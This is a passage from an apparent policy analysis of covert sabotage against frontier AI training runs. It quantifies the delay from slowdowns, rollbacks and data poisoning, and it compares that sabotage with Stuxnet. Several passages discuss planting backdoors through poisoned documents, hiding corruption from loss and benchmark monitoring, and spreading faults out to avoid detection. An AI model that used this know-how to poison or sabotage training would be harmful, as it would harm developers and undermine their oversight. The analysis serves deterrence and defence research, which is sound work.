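> share of speed lost × days it lasts

A 10 percent slowdown lasting 90 days delays the run by nine days. If nobody fixes it before the run ends, 90 days of work take 100 days, a delay of ten days.

If the owner has to go back to a checkpoint from just before the corruption began, the sum for a logical attack reduces to two terms:

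> days since onset + days of investigation

This assumes that training stops during the investigation. The following cases are invented, apart from the method of counting:

| Case | Days lost |
|---|---|
| 10 percent slowdown for 90 days | 9 |
| Corruption noticed after 7 days, 5 days of investigation | 12 |
| Corruption noticed after 30 days, 5 days of investigation | 35 |
| The same, but the owner goes back another 20 days to be safe | 55 |
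| Backdoor found at the end of a 90-day run, which starts again after 5 days | 95 |

A 10 percent slowdown would have to last 350 days to delay the run as much as the 35-day rollback. Corruption that goes undetected for a long time is therefore the more serious threat, but it is much harder to achieve. If the damage makes the model clearly worse, it tends to show up in the loss or in evaluations, so the owner finds it early and loses little progress. Damage that goes unnoticed for a month may be too slight to be worth undoing. In tests by Ma and colleagues, models trained on faulty servers drifted throughout pretraining, but their loss would not have justified a rollback.

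To delay a run by 35 days, corruption has to stay hidden for a month and then prove bad enough that the owner throws away a month of work. A backdoor is more likely to meet both conditions than a general loss of ability. It can also make rollback less useful, because the poisoned documents may be scattered through the data from the beginning. Suppose 250 documents are spread evenly over a 90-day run. By day 36 the model has trained on 100 of them, a number that did not produce a working backdoor in the tests by Souly and colleagues. An owner who found and removed the documents might therefore keep the first 36 days of training and repeat the other 54, though a cautious owner might start again from the beginning.

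Instead of starting again, the owner could train the model further on clean data or keep using it with restrictions. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect, by confining the agent to an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. That would make the agent somewhat less convenient to use but add little training time.

### A rollback or a loss of trust

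In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, doubts that sabotage of this kind can do more than delay a project. He argues that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference long before the run was complete. Even if they noticed late, they could return to the last good checkpoint. He adds that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides kept advancing at a reduced pace, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

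The corruption experiments largely support his claims about slower training and weaker models. But developers mostly track loss and benchmark scores, and a backdoor need not change either. Returning to "the last good checkpoint" helps only if the developer can tell which checkpoints are good.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney raises the possibility that China could insert a backdoor into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own model for sensitive uses. This could matter even if the model were finished on time, because a country seeking a decisive military advantage from AI would have to use the model in military systems.

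An attacker could easily make a false claim to have planted a hidden trigger in a model, and the owner would struggle to disprove it, since ordinary testing cannot rule out every possible trigger. But any rival could make the same claim about any model, and an owner who believed all such claims could never use one. An attacker who had planted a trigger could prove it by demonstrating the trigger, but that would also show the owner what to search for in the data and what to train out of the model.

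The harm from doubt also depends on what the owner wants to do with the model. A lab could keep using a suspect model for work that people or other software check, but keep it away from weapons and secret networks. That might hold up a military program for months without delaying the next model much. The next model could be delayed more if a backdoor could subtly damage the research itself. Hu and colleagues implanted one fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could implant something more flexible that is just as durable, such as a tendency to add hidden flaws tailored to each program the model writes.

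Delaney counts an attack campaign as successful sabotage only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. A 35-day rollback is about a fifth of that, so an attacker relying on rollbacks alone would have to force at least five more while the owner was looking for sabotage. Lasting distrust of the model could more easily cause a six-month delay, but it would delay the model's use rather than its creation.

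### The cost of getting in

An attacker can poison public web pages without entering the developer's systems, but needs access to corrupt the computation or the training code. Deterrence by sabotage requires that rival states be able to get into a project, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that security must still keep out criminals and other non-state groups.

AI is making it cheaper to break into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's two models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The testers had not deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts,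 the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The improvement was quick. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute had reported the first success on an easier simulation, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reported that the new model solved 86 of the 226 hacking challenges in a separate test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

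A state that once needed a skilled team to break into an ordinary company network might now only have to pay for some computing time. A real AI developer would be a harder target than the simulation. In the simulation, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and the developers of the strongest models have access to them before anyone else.

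The simulated attack could succeed within hours, but breaking in is only the first step in covert degradation. To force a 30-day rollback, an intruder would then have to reach the training systems, make a change that the developer's checks did not catch, and keep it hidden for a month.

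## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Large training runs fail so often that sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck. Meta expects about 80 ordinary failures a day with 100,000 accelerators, so its engineers would have little reason to suspect sabotage in any one failure.

### A few deliberate faults among thousands

A 90-day run with 80 ordinary faults a day has 7,200 in total. If a saboteur causes ten more, counting faults will not reveal them, because the daily total would vary by about nine in either direction even if every fault were an independent accident.

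Now suppose the owner has a test that checks each fault for signs of tampering. It catches all ten deliberate faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones, which is 72. The chance that a flag is right is therefore

> 10 ÷ (10 + 72) = 12 percent

That figure assumes the test catches all ten. If it catches only five, the figure falls to 5 ÷ 77, or 6.5 percent. A flag is still useful, since in the best case it raises the probability that a fault was deliberate from one in 721 to about one in eight. But 82 flags in 90 days is nearly one a day, and each needs an investigation.

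A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. On average, fewer than one ordinary fault would then set off both tests, and an interruption flagged by both would be sabotage about 93 percent of the time. But the mistakes may well coincide, because a botched software update could set off both tests. A flag from a single test is also more reliable in a smaller run, which has fewer interruptions. Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators had about nine interruptions a day, or 810 in 90 days, and at that rate a single flag would be right about 55 percent of the time.

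Staying hidden limits what the saboteur can achieve. Ten crashes that each stop the run for 15 minutes delay it by two and a half hours in total, so the owner would lose little by missing them all. Halving the run's speed would take 48 such crashes a day, which would raise the daily count from 80 to 128, far outside normal variation. A few hidden faults matter only if they do something worse than stop the run, such as corrupting the model.

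### How long honest faults take to trace

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that the accelerators in a run wait for one another, so a healthy machine may be the first to report a problem. Numerical errors are even harder to trace, because combining every machine's results erases any sign of which machine produced the error. The paper cites ByteDance's finding that engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to locate a faulty machine by hand.

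Some faults leave almost no evidence. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defective accelerator at ByteDance that froze a whole job without producing an error message on any machine. The job failed ten minutes later, when a time limit expired. Engineers ran a series of standard tests, but the fault reappeared only after they trained GPT-2, a small older model, on several machines for more than six hours. In another case, Wan and colleagues needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind a silent error that affected only certain types of data.

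Meta's record for its 32,000-accelerator job shows the same difficulty. Its software handled most failures automatically, but 37 interruptions involved numerical faults, either invalid numbers or silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters out of about two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server holding them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

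Newer tools locate the source of stalls and slowdowns much faster. Deng and colleagues' tool identifies the responsible accelerator within 20 seconds in 60 percent of cases. *CCL-D* (2026) describes another that did so within six minutes during a year's use on a cluster of 4,000 accelerators. These tools show which machine failed, but someone still has to work out why, and a stalled connection looks the same whether a part wore out or was tampered with.

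*From Detection to Recovery* compares 751 measurements, such as temperatures and error counts, across ten accelerator failures on the 504-accelerator cluster used to train Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. No single measurement stood out consistently across the different types of failure. Five organizations had to pool their monitoring data to isolate the cluster's storage bottleneck.

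Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. This doesn't prove that all three were broken, because operators excluded servers for slowness and sometimes as a precaution, as well as for confirmed defects. At least two of the three had repeatedly been slow.

### What can still give sabotage away

The records from Meta and Solar Open suggest that ordinary hardware trouble tends to stay with a few bad machines, so operators can test for it by replacing the machine where a fault appears. If the fault disappears, the machine was probably the cause. If the same fault returns on fresh machines, the cause is more likely to be in the code, the data or the settings.

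Most faults that follow a job are honest mistakes, though. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use. Engineers' own code caused 41 of them, and hardware or other infrastructure caused 21. Their code also caused five of 26 freezes, and infrastructure caused the other 21. When a job fails just after one of ByteDance's frequent code updates, engineers often can't tell whether the new code or a newly assigned machine is responsible.

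Another clue is whether the failing machines share a software version. Wang's system compares machines that are doing equivalent work and flags any that disagree with the majority. Meta's Llama 3 run had 128 equivalent copies of each part of the computation, so this kind of comparison would easily reveal tampering with one copy, but it would miss a change made to the program on every machine. To find such a change, engineers have to compare the job with one running an earlier version of the software. Even then, the cause may be innocent. Many of Meta's storage drives locked themselves against new data because of a bug in the manufacturer's firmware, the software built into the drives.

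Faults that occur close together are also suspicious. At an average of one fault every 18 minutes, the chance of ten independent faults occurring within ten minutes at any point in a 90-day run is less than one in 10,000, so a burst like that almost certainly has a common cause. But that cause may be a power cut or a failed network switch, and an attacker can avoid the pattern by spreading the faults out.

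Slowness is weaker evidence than any of these. Wang cites a five-month record in which machines that lagged behind the rest affected 42.5 percent of training jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of the accelerator time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes a fault that slows the connection between an accelerator and its server to less than a twelfth of its normal speed without recording an error. An engineer who found this could easily mistake it for covert degradation.

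Access records are more direct evidence of intent. They show which account logged in to a server or changed a file, and when. An unapproved change to the training code, made from the account of an engineer who was on vacation, would be much stronger evidence than any pattern of crashes. It would not be conclusive, since the engineer might have been working while away. A skilled intruder might also avoid leaving such evidence by deleting the record or using the account of someone who makes such changes every day.

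### The outages of November 2026

People can also see sabotage where there is none. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office services, grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase and took down services at Apple. An internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also went offline. Many people suspected a foreign attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged that the timing "can raise questions" (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*).

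ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that the organizations gave ordinary explanations: a software bug at Chase, an internal update at Apple and scheduled maintenance at the NSA. The flights stopped because workers replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable at a facility in Arkansas had flooded the aviation network with more data than an older system could handle. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer. An investigator who checked only the access records from the week of the outage would have missed the defect.

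The FBI worked on the investigations from the first day and found no sign of malicious activity. But officials had already damaged their credibility. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the transportation and homeland security secretaries gave varying explanations for the halt to air travel. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had suggested on television that AI might be responsible. He later told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that shoppers were meanwhile panic-buying and rumors of a coming blackout were spreading online.

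The outages had two of the features that would make an engineer suspect sabotage. They came close together, and at least one was connected to widely shared software. Clayton said some NSA systems had failed to restart after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped find those flaws, and many organizations were rushing to fix them at the same time.

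This kind of rush may become normal. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that as a technology executive he used to delay patches until others had found out whether they broke anything. He argues that companies can no longer wait, since attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. If AI developers also have to patch faster, they will probably cause more accidental failures, and deliberate ones will be harder to pick out.

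### Cause, intent and culprit

An investigator may find out what failed without learning whether anyone meant it to fail, or may establish that there was an attack without learning who was behind it. The second situation arose the same month, when someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. A person familiar with the breach told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that it was a cyberattack and that the agency had resolved the problem, but it was not clear who was responsible.

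An operator can recover from an ordinary crash without knowing its cause or exactly which machine failed. ByteDance removes suspect machines in whole groups, on the principle of "rapid isolation, not precise localization". The run can continue on other machines while engineers study the removed ones, provided that they have a checkpoint they trust. The hours or days that Meta spent explaining its numerical faults are therefore not all downtime.

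Corruption makes that last condition harder to meet, because recent checkpoints may contain it. Wang's system approves a checkpoint only after repeated computations match across machines, and otherwise returns to the most recent approved one. This check works for a faulty chip, but it would also approve a checkpoint produced by altered code running on every machine.

Recovering from sabotage could take much longer than replacing a broken machine. Removing a faulty chip ends the fault, but an intruder who still has access can repeat the attack after every restart. An owner who suspects tampering therefore has to find how the intruder got in, close that route and check how far back the changes go before relying on the run again. This work is the same whether the intruder came from a rival state, a criminal group or the owner's own staff, so the owner can recover without identifying the culprit.

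### Whether deterrence needs a culprit

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack knows whom to strike back at. An AI-enabled attack might imitate another country's coding style and methods, or come from a swarm of autonomous programs with no obvious operator. They conclude that mutual sabotage lacks one of the conditions that have kept nuclear rivals from attacking each other.

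In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on a government expecting its project to fail, whoever causes the failure.

Wildeford and Delaney are right about that part of the threat, and anonymity may even make it more credible. They also argue that fear of retaliation, possibly nuclear, could deter a state from sabotage. But a victim that cannot identify the saboteur will find it hard to retaliate, so their two objections partly cancel out.

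Hiding sabotage among ordinary failures conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal. They want states to begin with mild sabotage and escalate, so that the early attacks serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival recognizes it. Ten faults hidden among 7,200 would look like a slightly unlucky run, and the owner would have no reason to change course. To send the warning, the saboteur would have to make the attack obvious or privately admit to it, losing the protection of anonymity.

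The owner of a failed training run may suspect someone without proof. If only two countries are close to building the most powerful AI, each will probably blame the other for any serious failure. This makes sabotage intended as a warning easier to understand, but an accident could also be mistaken for a warning. A third country could exploit this suspicion by sabotaging one of the two and letting the other take the blame.

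## What Stuxnet and the other Natanz attacks achieved

The best-known attempt to disguise sabotage as ordinary breakdowns took place at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. International inspectors counted the centrifuges and measured their output before, during and after the attack, so outsiders can estimate how long it delayed enrichment.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges at Natanz raise that share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outward. One centrifuge raises it very little, so Iran linked them in cascades, which at the time had 164 machines each. The main product was low-enriched uranium, with about 3.5 percent uranium-235, which can fuel a power plant or be enriched further into material for a bomb.

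Stuxnet was a malicious program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that interfered with the computers controlling the centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an early version was apparently active by late 2007. It closed valves in a third of the cascades it attacked, perhaps to damage many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. It also took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

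A later version changed the centrifuges' speed for short periods, about four weeks apart, and turned off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that this version was much simpler and that the attackers had become less careful about secrecy. In January 2010, inspectors noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate. The failures apparently puzzled both the inspectors and the Iranian technicians replacing the centrifuges, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*.

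### What the inspectors counted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, reported on Natanz every few months. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records that Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges in the main plant by November 2, 2009. Three months later, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) reported that Iran had disconnected machines in 11 cascades and was removing others.

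Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in a few months. Up to 10 percent of the plant's centrifuges could fail in a normal year, and at that rate it would have taken about 14 months to lose as many. Albright and his colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a manufacturing fault.

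Even before the removals, Iran had begun running fewer machines. The table shows how many centrifuges it was feeding with gas:

| Date | Centrifuges in operation | Shortfall from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2009 | 4,920 | 0 |
| August 12, 2009 | 4,592 | 328 |
| November 2, 2009 | 3,936 | 984 |
| January 29, 2010 | 3,772 | 1,148 |
| May 24, 2010 | 3,936 | 984 |
| August 28, 2010 | 3,772 | 1,148 |
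| November 5, 2010 | 4,816 | 104 |

The first count comes from IAEA (2009) and the last from an IAEA report reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). The counts for August 2009, May 2010 and August 2010 are the number of operating cascades, from Albright and colleagues and IAEA (2010), multiplied by 164.

Enrichment stopped completely for up to a week in mid-November 2010. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) suspected that Stuxnet was the cause but had no proof. By February 20, 2011, Iran was running 31 cascades (IAEA 2011), or at least 5,084 centrifuges. Iran had taken almost 21 months to get back above its May 2009 level.

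The plant kept working throughout that time, so the delay was much shorter than 21 months. If the number of machines changed steadily between counts, the shortfall adds up to about 14,000 centrifuge-months, one centrifuge-month being one machine idle for one month. Dividing by the number of machines running in May 2009 gives the time lost:

> 14,000 ÷ 4,920 = 2.8 months

The November halt brings the total to about three months, assuming Iran would otherwise have kept 4,920 centrifuges running. But Iran was expanding the plant, and if all 36 cascades in the first two modules would otherwise have been running from August 2009, the loss by early November 2010 comes to nearly five months. Both figures count every idle machine, whether or not Stuxnet was the cause, and leave out any harm the earlier version did before May 2009.

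Output rose despite the losses. Inspectors verified that the plant had produced 839 kilograms of low-enriched uranium by November 17, 2008, 1,808 kilograms by November 22, 2009, and 3,135 kilograms by October 17, 2010. Average monthly output therefore rose by more than half, from about 80 kilograms between the first two dates to about 123 between the last two. Iran was also getting slightly more product from each kilogram of gas. Albright and colleagues note, however, that output was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, so it might have risen faster without the attack.

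### Why the estimates disagree

In June 2012 The New York Times reported internal Obama administration estimates that the attack had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. If that means lost output, it is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' figures. Only 17 months passed between the first and last counts in the table, so even a complete shutdown throughout that period would have lost less than 18 months of production. The estimate is closer to the time Iran took to get as many centrifuges running as before. Officials may also have had secret information about Iran's plans, or have counted harm from the earlier version of Stuxnet.

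Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security were more cautious. They judged that Stuxnet had failed if its goal was to destroy the whole plant quickly, but might have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number of machines without detection. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports the institute's later view that Stuxnet had a "significant" effect but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

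In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) argues that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she acknowledges that the program might have grown faster without Stuxnet but says "there was no setback during that period". She adds that the attack made Iran guard its facilities more carefully, while the rest of the world believed the program had suffered badly and let it progress quietly.

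Output did not fall, as Barzashka says, but a program can grow and still reach a given stockpile later than it would have without the attack. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, concluded that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts the setback at less than three months, close to the lower figure from the inspectors' counts.

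The attack was expensive for such a short delay. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars while Iran spent only tens of millions on defense, though she trusts these figures only to an order of magnitude. Much of the money went to intelligence, because the attackers had to know how the plant worked as well as how to break into its computers. Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

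Even so, the attackers may have thought the attack was worth its cost. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion.

### The attacks of 2020, 2021 and 2025

On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran's atomic energy organization admitted that this could slow production of new machines, and intelligence officials told The New York Times that recovery could take up to two years. But the explosion did not damage the underground plant. By November, Iran was running a cascade of advanced centrifuges there, using machines it had moved from a smaller pilot plant. It also announced plans to build a new assembly hall inside a nearby mountain.

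The next attack, on April 11, 2021, cut both the main and the backup power to the underground plant. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that power is easy to restore, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually. If they stop suddenly, they can shake themselves apart, and the gas inside turns solid.

Intelligence officials told The New York Times that restoring production after the blackout would take at least nine months. The blackout did cause damage, and in the IAEA's next quarterly report Iran's stockpile had grown only about half as much as in the previous quarter. But within a week of the blackout, Iran had responded by starting to enrich uranium to 60 percent in the pilot plant. This was its highest level yet and closer to weapons-grade uranium, which is usually about 90 percent uranium-235.

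In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants openly. Israeli air strikes destroyed the pilot plant and the electrical supply at Natanz, and the United States then bombed the underground halls there and another enrichment plant at Fordow. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the sudden loss of power had probably badly damaged or destroyed the underground centrifuges at Natanz before the American bombing.

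Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program differed widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the director of the CIA said that rebuilding key facilities would take years. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

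These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industrial plant could take years, but a small number of surviving or new centrifuges could turn uranium already enriched to 60 percent into bomb material much sooner. Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium when the attacks began. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. Outsiders therefore lost the kind of inspection records that let them check claims about Stuxnet.

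The official figures for 2020 and 2021 are also better estimates of repair time than of the delay to the program. Iran could not quickly replace its assembly hall or all its broken centrifuges, but it could use other machines and enrich to a higher level. An AI developer could likewise move a run to another site or improve a model it already has while it rebuilds.

### How far training clusters resemble centrifuges

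Stuxnet left Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium intact. Breaking centrifuges slows further enrichment but does not undo earlier work, much as breaking accelerators does not damage a saved checkpoint. A checkpoint is easier to protect than uranium because a developer can keep identical copies in several places. But it is harder to verify, because a laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while no comparable test can establish that a model has no backdoor.

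Iran also had many spare centrifuges. In November 2009, 4,756 of its 8,692 installed centrifuges were not in use, and the plant's design let workers replace broken machines quickly. AI developers keep far fewer spares. Alibaba's reserve of 6 percent would not cover a loss of 11 percent, the share of Iran's centrifuges that MIRI estimates Stuxnet affected.

Even permanently losing 11 percent of the accelerators would delay a 90-day run by only about 11 days if it could continue on the rest. Natanz and a training cluster differ more in how failures spread. When one of Iran's cascades broke down, the others kept enriching, while in a conventional training run one failed accelerator makes all the others wait. Fault-tolerant designs like Meta's reduce this difference.

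MIRI expects malware to have trouble reaching much AI hardware, because the hardware is spread among different organizations and varies in design. Operators might also turn off the power before the attack got far. This argument is good for a whole country's computing capacity but weaker for a single run, which often depends on thousands of accelerators of the same design running the same software.

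The operators at Natanz had to rely on a monitoring system that the attackers controlled. An intruder in a training cluster could similarly try to falsify the recorded loss. But the developer can test a copy of a checkpoint on a separate machine, whereas Iran could not move a running cascade elsewhere to check it. Software can also do less direct damage to accelerators than to centrifuges. A change of speed can destroy a rotor within minutes, while accelerators normally slow down or shut off if they get too hot. A sudden power cut like the one in 2021 would usually leave most accelerators usable.

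An AI company would probably be easier to get inside than Natanz was. The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Albright and colleagues think someone carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. Iran also bought equipment through smugglers, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged power units that Iran had obtained from Turkey. An AI developer that buys chips through intermediaries to evade export controls would run a similar risk. Even a developer that buys openly relies on outside software, cloud services and maintenance staff.

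An intruder might also learn more from an AI developer's computers than the attackers could from Iran's. Slayton explains that much of the knowledge needed to sabotage a physical plant exists only in engineers' heads, which is why Stuxnet required costly human spying. A training run is largely software, and an intruder could learn most of what happens in it from its code, settings and logs. Sabotaging the run could therefore cost less than Stuxnet did, although sabotaging its power or cooling plant would still require expertise in physical equipment.

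The replacement hardware may be better than what the attack destroyed. The centrifuges Stuxnet broke were an old and unreliable model, and Iran later installed more advanced ones. Accelerators become outdated within a few years, so a developer replacing them may end up with faster ones. But Iran could build its own centrifuges, while few companies can make the most advanced accelerators.

Stuxnet's method lost much of its value once Iran knew about it. The later attacks on Natanz involved an explosion, a power failure and finally bombs, and none is known to have relied on Stuxnet. An AI developer could repair a software flaw on every machine within days of finding it, much faster than Iran could rebuild a hall or dig into a mountain. The attacker might soon find another flaw, especially with the help of AI, but would still need a new way to do lasting damage each time to cause a long delay.

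## Moving a run to other computing sites

A developer that loses a data center can usually resume training elsewhere long before it can repair the site. Wildeford and Delaney give this as one reason to doubt that sabotage would stop a rival. The time this saves depends mainly on how many suitable accelerators the developer has left, because it can send nearly everything else a run needs over a network in a day or two.

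### What the new site needs

The developer needs a checkpoint that survived the attack, along with the code and the training data. For a model like the K2 Team's largest, a full checkpoint would be about 7.6 terabytes if it were ten times the size of the finished parameters. Google has trained a model across sites joined by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes as relatively achievable over existing connections between data centers. At 5 gigabits per second, the checkpoint would arrive in about three and a half hours. The 15.1 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, would take a little over a day, but training could start before all of it arrived. A developer that already keeps copies at several sites would not have to wait for these transfers.

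Finding the accelerators is harder. They need fast links to one another and should preferably match the old ones. A large run splits the model into slices that fit the memory and network of a particular cluster, so engineers moving the run to a different layout have to divide the saved state again and check that training continues as before. Moving to another manufacturer's chips also means replacing the low-level code written for the old ones. The switch is easier for a developer that already trains on both kinds.

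### How concentrated the computing is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would have the same peak speed. The table compares each developer's total with the capacity of the largest site it used, according to Epoch AI's data on individual data centers.

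| Developer | Total capacity (H100 equivalents) | Largest site | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 250,000 to 370,000 | 14 to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 170,000 to 410,000 | 17 to 41% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 278,000 | 45% |

OpenAI's range is wide because it shares the larger site with Microsoft. Meta was expanding its biggest site so fast around the new year that its size on December 31 is unclear. All the shares are rough and assume that the developer had the whole site to itself. Anthropic's total could plausibly be from 842,000 to 1,717,000, which would give its largest site between 27 and 56 percent of that total.

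Losing one site would therefore have left OpenAI or Google with at least about four-fifths of its capacity, and SpaceXAI with little more than half. SpaceXAI's second site was almost as large as its first, and together they held 90 percent of its capacity.

Both the sites and the companies' total capacity have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) projects that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple in 2026. If it exactly tripled, to 5.2 million H100 equivalents, the company's largest site would hold about 20 percent of the total at its current size of about 1.02 million. SpaceXAI's capacity has become more concentrated. In May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent one of the two big sites and part of the other to Anthropic, which left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, nearly all at one site.

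A developer's total computing capacity can also overstate what a particular run could use. Anthropic trains on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and its largest site at the end of 2025 contained only Trainium. Without that site, Anthropic would still have had 720,000 H100 equivalents, but the only other large Trainium site that Epoch AI identifies had about 200,000. A run that had used all of the lost site would have had to continue at the smaller site at 43 percent of its original speed or switch to different chips.

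### What the rest of the computing is doing

The developer has to replace only the capacity its run was using. That may be much less than the whole site, because one data center can handle many jobs at once or serve several users (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, as in 2024, they used an average of about 5 percent of the company's total computing in 2025, or about 87,000 H100 equivalents.

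A run uses far more than that average while it is under way. If the 100,000 GPUs that Huang cited for GPT-6 Astra were GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 14 percent of OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had lost a site of that size at that time, along with the run on it, it would still have had about 620,000 H100 equivalents for research. Diverting 40 percent of them would have restored the run to full speed. But experiments are often small and scattered, so the capacity freed by stopping them may be spread over several cities.

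### Training across several sites

The accelerators in a conventional run combine their results at every step, so developers prefer to put them all in one building. With Google's DiLoCo method, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps, sends in the total change in its parameters, and then continues from the merged model.

Douillard reports that this cut the bandwidth a run needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 in simulations with eight data centers. The design in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into 24 fragments and exchanging one at each step. Each fragment is updated once every 24 steps, and training continues during the transfer.

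An update contains one value for every parameter, so larger models need faster links. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) notes that one version of DiLoCo sends only four bits per value. At that rate, an update for a model with 375 billion parameters would be about 190 gigabytes and take five minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second. If the sites sent an update every 24 steps and each step took 20 seconds, they would have eight minutes to send each update, so the link would keep up. A model with two trillion parameters would need about 17 gigabits per second to send its update in the same eight minutes.

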